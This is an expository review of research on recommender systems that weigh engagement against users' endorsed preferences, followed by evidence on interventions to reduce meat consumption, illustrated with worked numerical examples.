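Participants also faced an unusual choice between reading the recommended article and letting the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Of those with an "ideal" recommendation, 60% chose the random pick, but everyone then had to read the recommended article. On a real platform, people who ignore a recommendation get nothing from it. Khambatta and colleagues found similar benefits among people who had chosen the article and people who hadn't, but participants read only one assigned article in one session, so we can't tell whether anyone would return to a feed full of such articles.

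The researchers picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely, so the two models would probably agree more often in an ordinary feed. Each article also had its own models, so the system could not score a new article until hundreds of people had rated it.

The experiment is an early result. Researchers have since studied people's own feeds on X and YouTube. Language models can also now describe a new post within seconds, so a system no longer needs hundreds of ratings to guess whether a post suits someone.

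### Weighing clicks against endorsement

Khambatta and colleagues compared two extremes, but a feed can also combine both kinds of prediction. Suppose Ruth's app predicts the chance that she will click on each clip and the chance that, if she watches it, she will be glad the next day that she did. It gives endorsement a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *w*) × click + *w* × endorsement

| Clip | Click | Endorsement | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 0.8 |
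|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.68 |
| Documentary | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | **0.76** |

The pranks come first when *w* is below about 0.43, and the documentary comes first when *w* is above about 0.67. Between those values, the cooking lesson comes first, although it has neither the highest chance of a click nor the highest chance of endorsement.

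The company can't find the right weight by testing which one produces the most clicks, because that test favours a weight of zero. It needs to measure something else, such as how Ruth feels about her evening the next day. It could also multiply the two chances to get the chance that she will watch a clip and be glad of it. The result is 27% for the pranks, 42% for the cooking lesson and 18% for the documentary, which scores lowest because she is unlikely to open it.

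### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) make the same point in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix when it still posted DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. That person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

In their model, each item has an enrichment value for each user, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. Users choose the option with the highest choice score, a weighted average of the two:

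choice score = *c* × enrichment + (1 − *c*) × temptation

After consuming an item, users rate it. The rating depends on a similar average, with a weight *f* in place of *c*. The key assumption is that *f* is larger than *c*, so people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it.

This assumption lets the system separate the two values. Suppose Ruth's *c* is 0.25 and her *f* is 0.75. Her clicks imply a choice score of 7 for the prank compilation, and her rating implies a score of 5:

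0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 7

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 5

The only solution is an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. If Ruth used the same weights for choosing and rating, her rating would add no information beyond her clicks, and the system couldn't separate the two values. In practice, everyone's weights are also unknown, so the system estimates them together with the values by searching for the numbers that best reproduce everyone's past choices and ratings.

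The model also includes what people could do instead of using the platform. The table gives invented values for Ruth.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Cooking lesson | 7 | 5 | 5.50 |
| Prank compilation | 4 | 8 | 7.00 |
| Scrolling on another app | 2 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Sleep | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |

When Ruth would otherwise scroll on another app, recommending the documentary backfires. The other app has a higher choice score than the documentary, so she leaves for it, and it is worth 2 to her. The cooking lesson is the best recommendation because it is tempting enough to keep her and is worth 7. If her alternative is sleep, the documentary is tempting enough to keep her, and it is worth 10. Once she has seen the documentary, the app should recommend nothing, because sleep is worth more to her than either of the other clips.

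Adding an option can also harm the user. If the app shows the pranks beside the documentary, Ruth picks the pranks and gets 4 instead of 10. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform does best by recommending, at each step, the single item that maximises the enrichment it expects the user to get, on or off the platform. The proof assumes the platform has full information, except that it need not know which alternative the user has at that moment.

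Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the items on it, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives. They give the example of cat videos that keep someone from gambling online.

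They also used real film ratings from the site MovieLens. The data don't include which recommendations users saw or turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Both tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as modelled, but not that people actually behave this way.

The key assumption is plausible for films, which people often rate after some thought, but it looks weaker for food. If Martin's delivery app asks him to rate a burger, he will probably give it five stars because it was hot and tasted good. The rating would reflect the pleasure that tempted him, and the app would overestimate how much he endorses eating burgers. The app would do better to ask whether he is glad he ordered it.

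Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the model also suits services such as Netflix, where people choose from a list, better than feeds where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. Ruth's app starts the next clip automatically, so she often makes no choice for the system to learn from.

### Treating return visits as a sign of value

Brown argues that a recommender can't infer people's second-order preferences from behavioural data, so it has to ask about them. Researchers at Meta are more optimistic about one kind of behaviour, whether people come back. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, starts from the idea that an impulsive session may bring someone back soon afterwards, whereas a valuable one keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

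They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. (Seismologists use such models for aftershocks.) At any moment, the rate at which Ruth opens the app is

μ + the sum, over all her past visits, of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*)]

Here μ is her basic rate of visiting and *s* is the time since a past visit. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of lasting value. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits each effect triggers directly, and they depend on what Ruth watched. β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the effects fade. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades faster.

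In most of their simulations, the researchers set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. Suppose time is measured in days and a visit triggers as many further visits through impulse as through lasting value. Just after the visit, impulse raises Ruth's rate of return four times as much as lasting value does. The two effects are equal after about 11 hours, and a day after the visit lasting value adds five times as much as impulse. If Ruth tends to return before midnight after an evening of prank clips, but the next day after an evening of cooking lessons, the system can learn that she values the cooking lessons more. It then ranks clips by lasting value alone.

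Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will reveal both effects. One condition is that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. A feed would violate this condition if it reacted to a user's absence, for instance by saving its most compelling clips for people who have stayed away.

They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. It recovered the tastes of users like Ruth well when the two effects faded at clearly different speeds, and very badly when they faded at the same speed. When impulse and value conflicted even slightly, ranking by both gave users little more than half the value they could have had. The method also needs a lot of data. To test the fading speeds, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user. Ruth would need about 280 years to produce that many visits if she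 opened her app ten times a day. A platform would have to combine data from similar users, which the researchers suggest it could do.

The assumption that impulse fades quickly may also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, in which people might keep returning whatever their experience. But habits can last for weeks. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people still used their phones less four to six weeks after payments for cutting down ended. If a habit of watching pranks lasts that long, the system will misclassify it as lasting value. Ruth might also return because her friends are there.

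Return visits would be an even worse measure of what Martin endorses. He can't give up eating the way someone can give up watching videos, so he will come back to a delivery app whether or not he endorses what he ate. If he orders a burger every Wednesday for a year and regrets each one, a system that tracks return visits will count those orders as lasting value. If he succeeds in eating less meat by cooking lentils at home, he stops using the app, and the system will score its last recommendations to him as failures. A better sign would be whether Martin chooses the burger again when he orders a day ahead, or after a few weeks without one.

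### Building in a reason to stop

A recommender can learn which clips Ruth values and still keep her up too late. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) combines two modules with opposite aims. The "PutIn" module gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The "PutOut" module gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session goes on too long.

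The researchers tested the design on simulated users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. When the system only maximised engagement, users for whom most content was highly addictive mostly ended up using the platform addictively. Adding PutOut reduced this, but over time many users left the platform entirely. The design worked better when PutIn learned more slowly, and better still when each user response updated both modules. More users then settled into a mix of short visits and other activities.

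These results come from a simplified world in which the researchers decided in advance which states were healthy. With a real person, someone has to decide when a session has become too long. Ruth has already done so by setting a 20-minute limit.

### Ranking tweets by what people say they want to see

Recommenders can also choose what to show based on users' own statements. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The final version of the paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

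A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each participant, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

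Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected tweets that were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically differ from one another) and more hostile by 0.24. Participants liked Twitter's selection only slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

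Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

However, nearly all of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. People may sincerely endorse such a feed, but some of the harm falls on the people being insulted.

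Each tweet could score only 1, 0 or −1, so many tied, and the researchers had ordered tied tweets at random. When they instead ranked the hostile ones lower, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side and no longer favoured the reader's own side more than the other feeds did. This small change gives weight to a value that users hadn't expressed, but it only affects the order of tweets that tied on users' own answers.

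The test has limits. The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform could search more widely for civil tweets from the other side, and users might welcome them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers knew each person's answer about every tweet, but a platform would have to predict most of those answers.

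In a newer study, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, instead of about individual posts (Stanford, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). They then compared those values with the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

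The team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that re-ranking this way could echo people's tastes, much as Milli and colleagues' feed favoured the reader's own side. People may also want to see some posts that conflict with their values, so that they know what their opponents are saying.

### Asking while people scroll

Most tools that let people describe their ideal feed rely on them to open a settings page and keep the description up to date. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead tried asking people during use, with *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts.

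Suppose Ruth installs it and asks to see more cooking lessons and to avoid pranks. Compass then does several things:

- It uses a language model to describe each upcoming video from its title, tags and a few still images, and compares the description with her requests.
- When it is unsure whether a video fits, it asks her. If she says that a clip about knife skills counts as cooking, it widens the request.
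- When she dislikes a video after watching several similar ones, it offers to add that topic to her list.
- If less than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match a request, it searches for suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more of them. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos itself.
- It removes videos that she asked to avoid before she sees them.

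In a ten-day comparison, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version, which let them list the same kinds of request on a separate page but did not prompt them or keep adjusting the feed.

| Average per participant | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing requests | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that matched a "see more" request | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
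| Feeling of control over the feed (out of 7) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The seven people without prompts made only one change between them, and one person forgot the system existed. They rarely pressed the button to readjust their feeds, even though their feeds matched their requests less well. The prompts don't seem to have worsened the experience, since both groups found their version about equally easy to use.

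The higher share of videos matching people's requests is partly built in, because Compass finds and inserts such videos. It shows that the feed followed the requests, but not that the requests were wise or that people's evenings were better. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with 15 participants those differences could easily be due to chance. Most participants were young adults whom the researchers found through personal connections and word of mouth.

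Nearly all the requests were about topics. Few participants asked for a slower pace, more variety or help with compulsive use, although Compass showed them summaries of their viewing. Barua and colleagues suspect that prompting people during a video makes them think about what is on the screen. With Compass, Ruth might get an excellent hour of cooking lessons and still go to bed at eleven.

### Designing a feed for somebody else

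Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young American adults to design a news feed. They first gave each person one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. They then showed the person eight different posts of the same kinds and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. People gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

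All 20 participants in the next stage had engaged with low-quality news while giving it at most one coin. Each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds differed from that ranking even more than random feeds did and put trustworthy sources near the top.

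Their feeds also contained about as broad a mix of political views as the engagement-based one, whereas the answers of Milli and colleagues' participants favoured their own side. This may be because Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues asked them to act as designers and decide what a feed ought to contain for somebody else. People may value a balanced feed in principle and still not want to read the other side's posts. Kim and colleagues add that 30% of their participants were political independents.

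The participants thought their feeds were better and more satisfying, but no one had to use them. The researchers also left out the few people whose behaviour and coins matched, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The study is more useful as a source of criteria, such as accuracy and diversity, that a designer could ask users to weigh.

### What to watch for

People can easily be too ambitious when they describe their ideals. Ruth can fill a list of requests with documentaries without committing to watch them, as the *Lawrence of Arabia* viewer did with a DVD queue. The app can check her requests by asking again after she has watched something. If she skips nine documentaries out of ten and is no happier with the one she watches than with a cooking lesson, the app should ask whether she still wants them.

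People may also leave a feed that they find dull, as many of Livella and colleagues' simulated users did. However, a field trial suggests that a platform can stop ranking by engagement without this happening. Northwestern (2026) describes a two-month experiment with an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. But that feed wasn't based on participants' own preferences, so the trial doesn't show that people would stay with one that was.

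Leaving isn't always a sign of failure either. If Ruth closes the app and goes to sleep, the feed has done what she wanted, but if she opens another app and scrolls until midnight, it hasn't. The company can't tell from its own records which she did. It could ask a few users the next day what they did after they left, similar to the brief surveys about life off the platform that Anwar and colleagues propose.

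Answering questions also becomes tiring. Milli and colleagues asked people several questions about each of roughly 20 tweets, and although they excluded those who failed attention checks, they couldn't rule out that fatigue had affected the answers. A platform that asked this many questions every evening would soon get answers only from its most patient users. Compass limits the burden by prompting users mainly when it is uncertain and letting them choose how often it does so. As it learned, users' likelihood of rejecting a prompt fell by about three percentage points per session.

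A feed that starts with good answers can still drift back towards engagement. Ruth might state a preference once a month but swipe past hundreds of clips in a week, so a system that keeps learning from both will soon have far more evidence about her impulses. Compass counters this by regularly checking the feed against the user's requests. The same drift can happen inside a company if managers judge each change by daily visits. Agarwal and colleagues warn that even return visits are a flawed target, because a platform can gain daily users by making each session so tempting that people keep coming back on impulse alone.

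## Helping people eat less meat, in canteens and in apps

Martin could try to resist meat at every meal, or pledge to give it up for a month. His canteen could also serve the vegetarian dish unless people asked for something else, which would take him almost no effort. Researchers have tested methods across this range, often with university students.

### Tips for resisting meat

Psychologists distinguish two types of self-control strategy. Situational strategies change the circumstances before a temptation arises, for example by choosing a restaurant with plenty of vegetarian dishes. Mental strategies change what people think about or pay attention to once they are tempted. The process model of self-control predicts that situational strategies work better, because they can prevent the conflict from arising. Ruth, for example, should do better by charging her phone in the kitchen than by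 lying in bed with it and reminding herself that she needs sleep.

*Self-control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026) tested this prediction with 156 German students who ate meat at least four times a week and wanted to eat less. In the first week, the students ate as usual and recorded the meat they ate in a phone diary app every evening. For the next three weeks, the researchers told all of them to cut down. Each morning, one group received a mental tip, another received a situational tip, and a third alternated between the two. The fourth group received only a reminder to fill in the diary. A month later, everyone kept the diary for one more week.

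All four groups ate a good deal less meat. The share of main meals without meat rose from 59% to 72%, and the average meat portion in the other meals fell from about 112 to 99 grams. The tips made meat-free meals somewhat more common. The odds of a meat-free meal rose 27% more in the groups with tips than in the group without. A student who would otherwise have eaten 70 meat-free meals out of 100 would eat about 75 with tips, or roughly one more a week. Both types of tip together worked better than one. Situational tips worked no better than mental ones, although students found them more helpful.

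The total amount of meat tells a different story:

| Group | Change in meat per main meal during the three weeks | Change one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Both types of tip | −20.8 g | −24.2 g |
| Situational tips | −18.7 g | −21.1 g |
| Mental tips | −14.3 g | −14.5 g |
| No tips | −16.7 g | −20.2 g |

On average, the groups with tips cut only 1.3 grams more meat per meal than the group without, with a 95% interval from cutting 8.5 grams more to cutting 5.9 grams less. One extra meat-free meal a week would save about 5 grams per meal (100 grams spread over 21 meals). That is well within the interval, so the tips may have saved that much meat or none at all. Seffen and colleagues had hoped to recruit 252 students, which would have given a more precise estimate.

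### Why the students without tips also ate less

The students who got no tips cut their meat intake by about 50 grams a day, more than a third of what participants were eating at the start. They kept a diary, but they also wanted to eat less meat and the researchers had told them to. Seffen and colleagues suggest that these students may also have found their own strategies. But the researchers consider the diary itself a powerful method, because people who record what they eat can see how far they are from their goal. Every group kept a diary, so the trial can't show how much of the reduction the diary caused.

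Two other trials help answer this. Marty, Biehlmann and colleagues (2025), in *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, studied 366 French students who had signed up to eat less meat for a month. About half started in February, while the others had to wait until June. The waiting students kept no diary and only filled in questionnaires in January, February and May, but they still reported eating 33 grams less meat a day in February than in January, and 47 grams less in May.

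In *Monitoring a meat-free pledge with smartphones*, Piazza, Gregson and colleagues (2022) followed 325 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Most were students, and they didn't have to want to eat less meat to take part. The control group answered a daily survey about what they had eaten, where meat appeared only as part of a list of 17 foods. After 28 days, the control group was eating about as much meat as before.

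So people can eat less meat without keeping a food diary, and keeping one doesn't guarantee that they will. Deciding to eat less meat may matter more than recording meals, but the trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

Some people may also have reported eating less than they did. The French students who were still waiting to start their challenge reported eating 369 fewer calories a day in May than in January. That is a large fall, about 18%, and some of them may have grown tired of a questionnaire with 125 foods and drinks. Their reported meat consumption fell by about 42%, so general carelessness can't explain all of that drop. But people who have signed up for an "Eat Less Meat" challenge may be especially likely to forget to report meat they ate.

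A meat diary is like the screen-time report on Ruth's phone, but Martin has to think about each meal to fill in his diary, while Ruth's phone compiles the report for her and she can ignore it.

The German students' satisfaction with their diets also rose, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale during the three weeks and 0.7 points a month later. It rose whether or not they had received tips. This is some evidence that they endorsed the change, which we couldn't tell just from how much meat they ate.

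### Pledges and if-then plans

The French students could pledge to eat meat six times a week, three times or not at all. They made this decision once and then had to keep the pledge for a month. They received recipes and almost daily posts on Instagram. Frie and colleagues tested a programme that required more work. Participants set a goal, planned an action every day and received weekly feedback.

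*Supporting Sustainable Food Consumption* (Loy, Wieber and colleagues, 2016) tested if-then plans, which link an action to a situation in advance. Participants wrote down a goal, imagined the best result of reaching it, and identified the two main obstacles. They then made two plans for each obstacle, one to prevent it and one to overcome it. For example, someone who often comes home from sport craving meat might plan to cook with half the meat and more vegetables. Both groups read about the effects of eating meat, but the control group did not do the planning exercise.

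| Trial | Method | Extra reduction compared with the control group | Extra reduction later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frie and colleagues | Goals, daily plans and feedback | 40 g a day at the end of the programme | 12 g a day after four more weeks (could be chance) |
| Marty and colleagues | One-month pledge | 34 g a day during the month | 3 g a day after three more months (could be chance) |
| Loy and colleagues | If-then plans | 19 g a day in the first week (could be chance) | 23 g a day in the fourth week |

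In both studies in the first two rows, people kept most of their reduction, and the difference between groups shrank partly because the comparison group cut down too. After Frie and colleagues' programme ended, average consumption rose from 96 to 107 grams a day in the programme group, while it fell from 138 to 122 grams in the control group, whose members were also trying to eat less meat. Both groups were still eating about half as much meat as at the start. The French students who had pledged kept 50 grams of their 67-gram reduction, and the waiting students caught up with them. Pledges and programmes may therefore speed up a change that many motivated people would manage anyway.

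Frie and colleagues' control group came up with 16 strategies on their own, ten of which resembled those offered to the other group. But the size of the fall in meat consumption is doubtful, because participants reported eating more than 1.5 kilograms of meat on 16 days, and 14 of those days were in the first week. Leaving out those days lowers the control group's starting figure from 231 to 202 grams a day.

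The if-then plans had the most lasting effect of the three, but only 55 people completed that trial. The planners also ate more meat at the start, 109 grams a day compared with 87 in the other group, and both groups ended at just under 60. The planners' larger reduction may be partly due to their higher starting point.

The plans helped only people who already had at least a moderate intention to eat less meat. Among people who made plans, those with stronger intentions cut down more. In the control group, the strength of people's intentions hardly predicted what they did, which is the intention-behaviour gap. A delivery app could therefore help Martin by offering him such plans, but they would probably do nothing for his neighbour who loves sausages.

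Piazza and colleagues asked people to make a stricter pledge, to do their best to eat no meat for 28 days. In Germany, pledgers ate meat over three-quarters less often than the control group, but in the United Kingdom they ate it only about a quarter less often. Pledgers also craved meat more than the control group, although the researchers had expected them to crave it less.

A month after the pledge ended, pledgers were eating about as much meat as before it began, though this result is imprecise because it is based on what people ate on a single day. In the phone experiment, by contrast, the reduction outlasted the payments. The French pledgers, however, still reported weaker meat-eating habits than the waiting group three months later. It remains unclear whether a month with little or no meat weakens the habit for long.

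Ruth's app limit can close the app when her time runs out. Martin's pledge would be weaker, because the burger would still be on the menu.

### One day a week

Meat Free Monday asks for a much smaller commitment. Faunalytics' *Why Some People Stick With Meat-Free Monday And Others Don’t* describes a study of 594 subscribers to the campaign's emails who still ate some meat. The 334 who answered a second survey a month later had eaten no meat on an average of 3.8 of the five Mondays. They had about 16 meat-free days over the month, including those Mondays, so many of them probably ate little meat to begin with. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of those Mondays would have been meat-free anyway.

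*Social support is key to eating less meat, new study finds* (Bemment, 2026) reports that participants who lived with regular meat eaters had fewer meat-free days. This fits the earlier finding that people trying to eat less meat slip more often when their companions are eating it. Participants who had been involved with the campaign for longer did better, but perhaps only because those who found it hard had left.

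Veganuary requires a bigger change, since people eat a vegan diet throughout January. Researchers in Scotland found that it had helped introduce people to other diets, but most of those they questioned had not kept up the change, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Veganuary momentum fades as participants struggle to maintain meat-free options beyond January*.

### Changing what people find in the kitchen or canteen

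Other methods change the food available to people. In *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, researchers gave half of 115 regular meat eaters free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes, success stories and information about the benefits of eating less meat. At the end of that period, this group ate 63 grams less meat a day than the control group, a reduction of nearly half. Four weeks later, the difference was still 39 grams.

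These differences are larger than those for pledges and plans, but a large difference was also easier to produce, because the control group received no help and no advice to change, while Frie and colleagues had asked their control group to cut down. The trial also can't separate the effect of the free food from that of the recipes and information.

A canteen can make vegetarian food easier to choose by offering more of it. The model of impulsive browsing described earlier suggests why this might work. Suppose a menu has ten dishes, eight with meat, and each dish has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice. Martin then chooses on impulse 65% of the time and picks meat in 80% of those cases, so he eats meat 52% of the time. If the canteen replaces three of the meat dishes with equally tempting vegetarian ones, he eats meat 33% of the time.

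The same change also affects his neighbour, who would choose sausages on reflection. The neighbour goes from eating meat 87% of the time to 67%, a fall of about 20 percentage points, similar to Martin's. Most changes to a menu or a buffet affect everyone, whether or not they want to eat less meat, and most of the meat eaters in Laffan and colleagues' survey had no plans to. A canteen that makes such changes can't say that it is only helping people like Martin, so it still has to consider whether it is right to steer the others, a separate question discussed earlier.

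Canteens often make several changes at once. In *Examining the effectiveness of promotional nudges increasing plant-based food choices*, Anderson, Bains and colleagues (2024) increased the proportion of plant-based dishes in a Canadian university dining hall, moved the dishes, and gave them labels that emphasised taste. A canteen manager could copy all three changes, but a pilot like this can't show which of them are worth making.

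Canteens can change the order of dishes at almost no cost. The review *Identifying effective interventions to promote consumption of protein-rich foods* describes a Danish experiment in which 65 men served themselves lunch from a buffet that weighed what they took. For about half of them, the researchers changed the serving order and put the fruit and vegetables in separate bowls instead of mixing them. These men took 156 grams of meatballs on average, and the other group took 195. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment covered a single lunch.

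### Defaults, and what people eat afterwards

A default is what people get if they do nothing. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* describes an American university study in which people who received a vegetarian menu by default had 4.1 times the odds of choosing a vegetarian meal. If 20% of diners would otherwise choose one, about 51% would with the default. *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites one review that concluded defaults reduce meat consumption. For healthier food, there is evidence that defaults change what people select, but it is less clear that they change what people eat.

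That distinction matters for meat too, because people can make up for a vegetarian lunch by eating more meat later. Suppose a default removes 100 grams of meat from Martin's lunch and he eats 40 grams more than usual at dinner. The canteen will record a reduction of 100 grams, but he has eaten only 60 grams less.

People can even compensate during the same meal. *Effect of a portion-size default nudge on meat consumption and diner satisfaction* reports experiments at Stanford University in which researchers changed the default portion size at one serving station in a dining hall. In one analysis, diners took about 22 kilograms less meat from that station at lunch, but only about 11 kilograms less across the whole hall, as one would expect if some diners got more meat from the other stations. At dinner, the amount taken from the station rose slightly. All these differences could be due to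 chance, so the experiments don't establish that the change worked or that people compensated for it. But measuring only that station at lunch would have made the change look twice as effective.

Sales records have the same weakness on a larger scale. They can cover months of purchases at a cafeteria, but they leave out what its customers eat at home. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) used 4,099 purchases to study a vegetarian default in a university cafeteria, and also examined whether diners resisted it.

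In apps, the equivalent of a vegetarian default is a chronological feed that appears unless the user asks for the ranked one. Like the canteen's default, it also affects people who don't want to cut down.

### How small the average effect is

Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined the results of the more rigorous trials. They included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, had reasonably large groups, and gave the control group no treatment. This left 41 studies with 112 interventions and about 87,000 participants.

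The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. The French students ate an average of 114 grams of meat a day, with a standard deviation of the same size, so for them the effect would be about 8 grams a day. Journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect, and when Green and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell to 0.01 standard deviations, or about 1 gram a day.

The average hides some differences between methods:

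| Interventions | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.07 |
| Appeals to animal welfare | 0.03 |
| Appeals to health | 0.08 |
| Appeals to the environment | 0.09 |
| Changes to the setting | 0.21 |
| Separate set of trials aimed only at red and processed meat | 0.25 |

The figure for changes to the setting comes from just three estimates in two studies, one of which put the vegetarian option at eye level on a cafeteria's menu board. Most other studies of this kind measured only hypothetical choices or what people took immediately. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards, the overall average rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Weaker methods seem to produce larger effects, which is a reason to be cautious about the fourfold odds in the default study.

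The figure for red and processed meat may also overstate the benefit of those interventions, because the trials didn't measure whether people ate more chicken or fish instead. For someone with Martin's concerns, that switch could be worse than no change.

Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the analysis for its open data and code but objects that it excluded small studies unnecessarily, did not seriously assess the risk of bias, and involved a lot of guessing about effect sizes. For example, when a paper reported no effect but gave too little information to calculate one, Green and colleagues entered 0.01. This could make the average effect too low if some of those trials had missed a modest effect.

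The analysis also mostly addresses a different question from Martin's. More than two-thirds of the estimates (77 of 112) came from attempts to persuade people to eat less meat, and he is already persuaded. Its rule about control groups excludes trials like Frie and colleagues', where everyone wanted to cut down and the control group received some help. In those trials, consumption fell substantially in nearly every group. The near-zero average is strong evidence against expecting much from leaflets and films, but weaker evidence about practical help for people who want to eat less meat.

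### Recipe sites, delivery apps and online shops

Systems that recommend food learn from different kinds of behaviour, some of which are closer than others to what people endorse. Martin may click on a picture of ribs and then cook lentils, because a click doesn't commit him to a meal. An order from a delivery app does, but he often places it when he is hungry and wants to eat within the hour. He fills his online supermarket basket days before most of the meals, so those choices are more like the ones people make in advance, when temptation is further away.

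An online shop can lose that advantage by opening with a list of what Martin bought last time. Sausages he bought in one weak moment then become the default for the following week, much as happened with the smart pantry.

*Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* describes an American experiment in which low-income shoppers received an online basket already filled with a nutritionally balanced selection. Over five weeks, they bought fewer calories, and less calorie-dense food, than a control group. The experiment was about healthier food rather than meat, and purchases don't show what people ate elsewhere. But it lasted longer than a single meal, and a shop could easily adapt the method to meat. Martin's basket could start with the ingredients for six vegetarian dinners and one with meat, and he could replace anything he didn't want.

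A delivery app could use small obstacles instead. The same paper describes a Danish buffet where students took an average of 0.7 packs of butter each when it was within easy reach, but 0.3 when they had to ask for it. That study was also about healthier eating. For Martin, the app could show meat dishes only after an extra tap. He might well tap when he really wants a burger, but he would no longer order one just because he saw it first.

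Anwar and colleagues pointed out that a worthy recommendation in a feed is useless if nobody takes it, and this also applies to the dish an app lists first. Suppose that when Martin turns down the first dish, he orders a beef burger 80% of the time. If the app puts lentil soup first and he accepts it 10% of the time, he will order beef 72% of the time. If it puts a bean burger first and he accepts it 40% of the time, he will order beef 48% of the time. The bean burger is the better recommendation even if, on reflection, he would rate the soup more highly.

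An app that ranks by past orders will rarely detect this. If Martin has never seen the bean burger near the top, he has had little chance to order it, and the app will treat the lack of orders as evidence that he doesn't want it. It would have to show him unfamiliar vegetarian dishes now and then to learn which ones he likes.

Recipe recommenders may be a good place to start, because people cutting down on meat already look for recipes. About half of the respondents in the Meat Free Monday study had visited the campaign's recipe pages, more than had used any other part of its website. Trying new vegetarian recipes was also one of the most common strategies in Frie and colleagues' control group. If a site had data showing that Martin often cooked chilli, it could suggest a version with beans. He would be more likely to make that than a dish chosen only because it contains no meat.

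Martin's goal is also about how often he eats meat. He wants it once a week, so whether a burger suits him depends on whether he has already had meat that week. A system that gives every dish a fixed score for endorsement can't represent this. The app would need to count his meat meals, leaving burgers in their usual place until he had ordered one and then moving them down for the rest of the week. He would have to enter meals he ate elsewhere, such as the roast at his parents' house.

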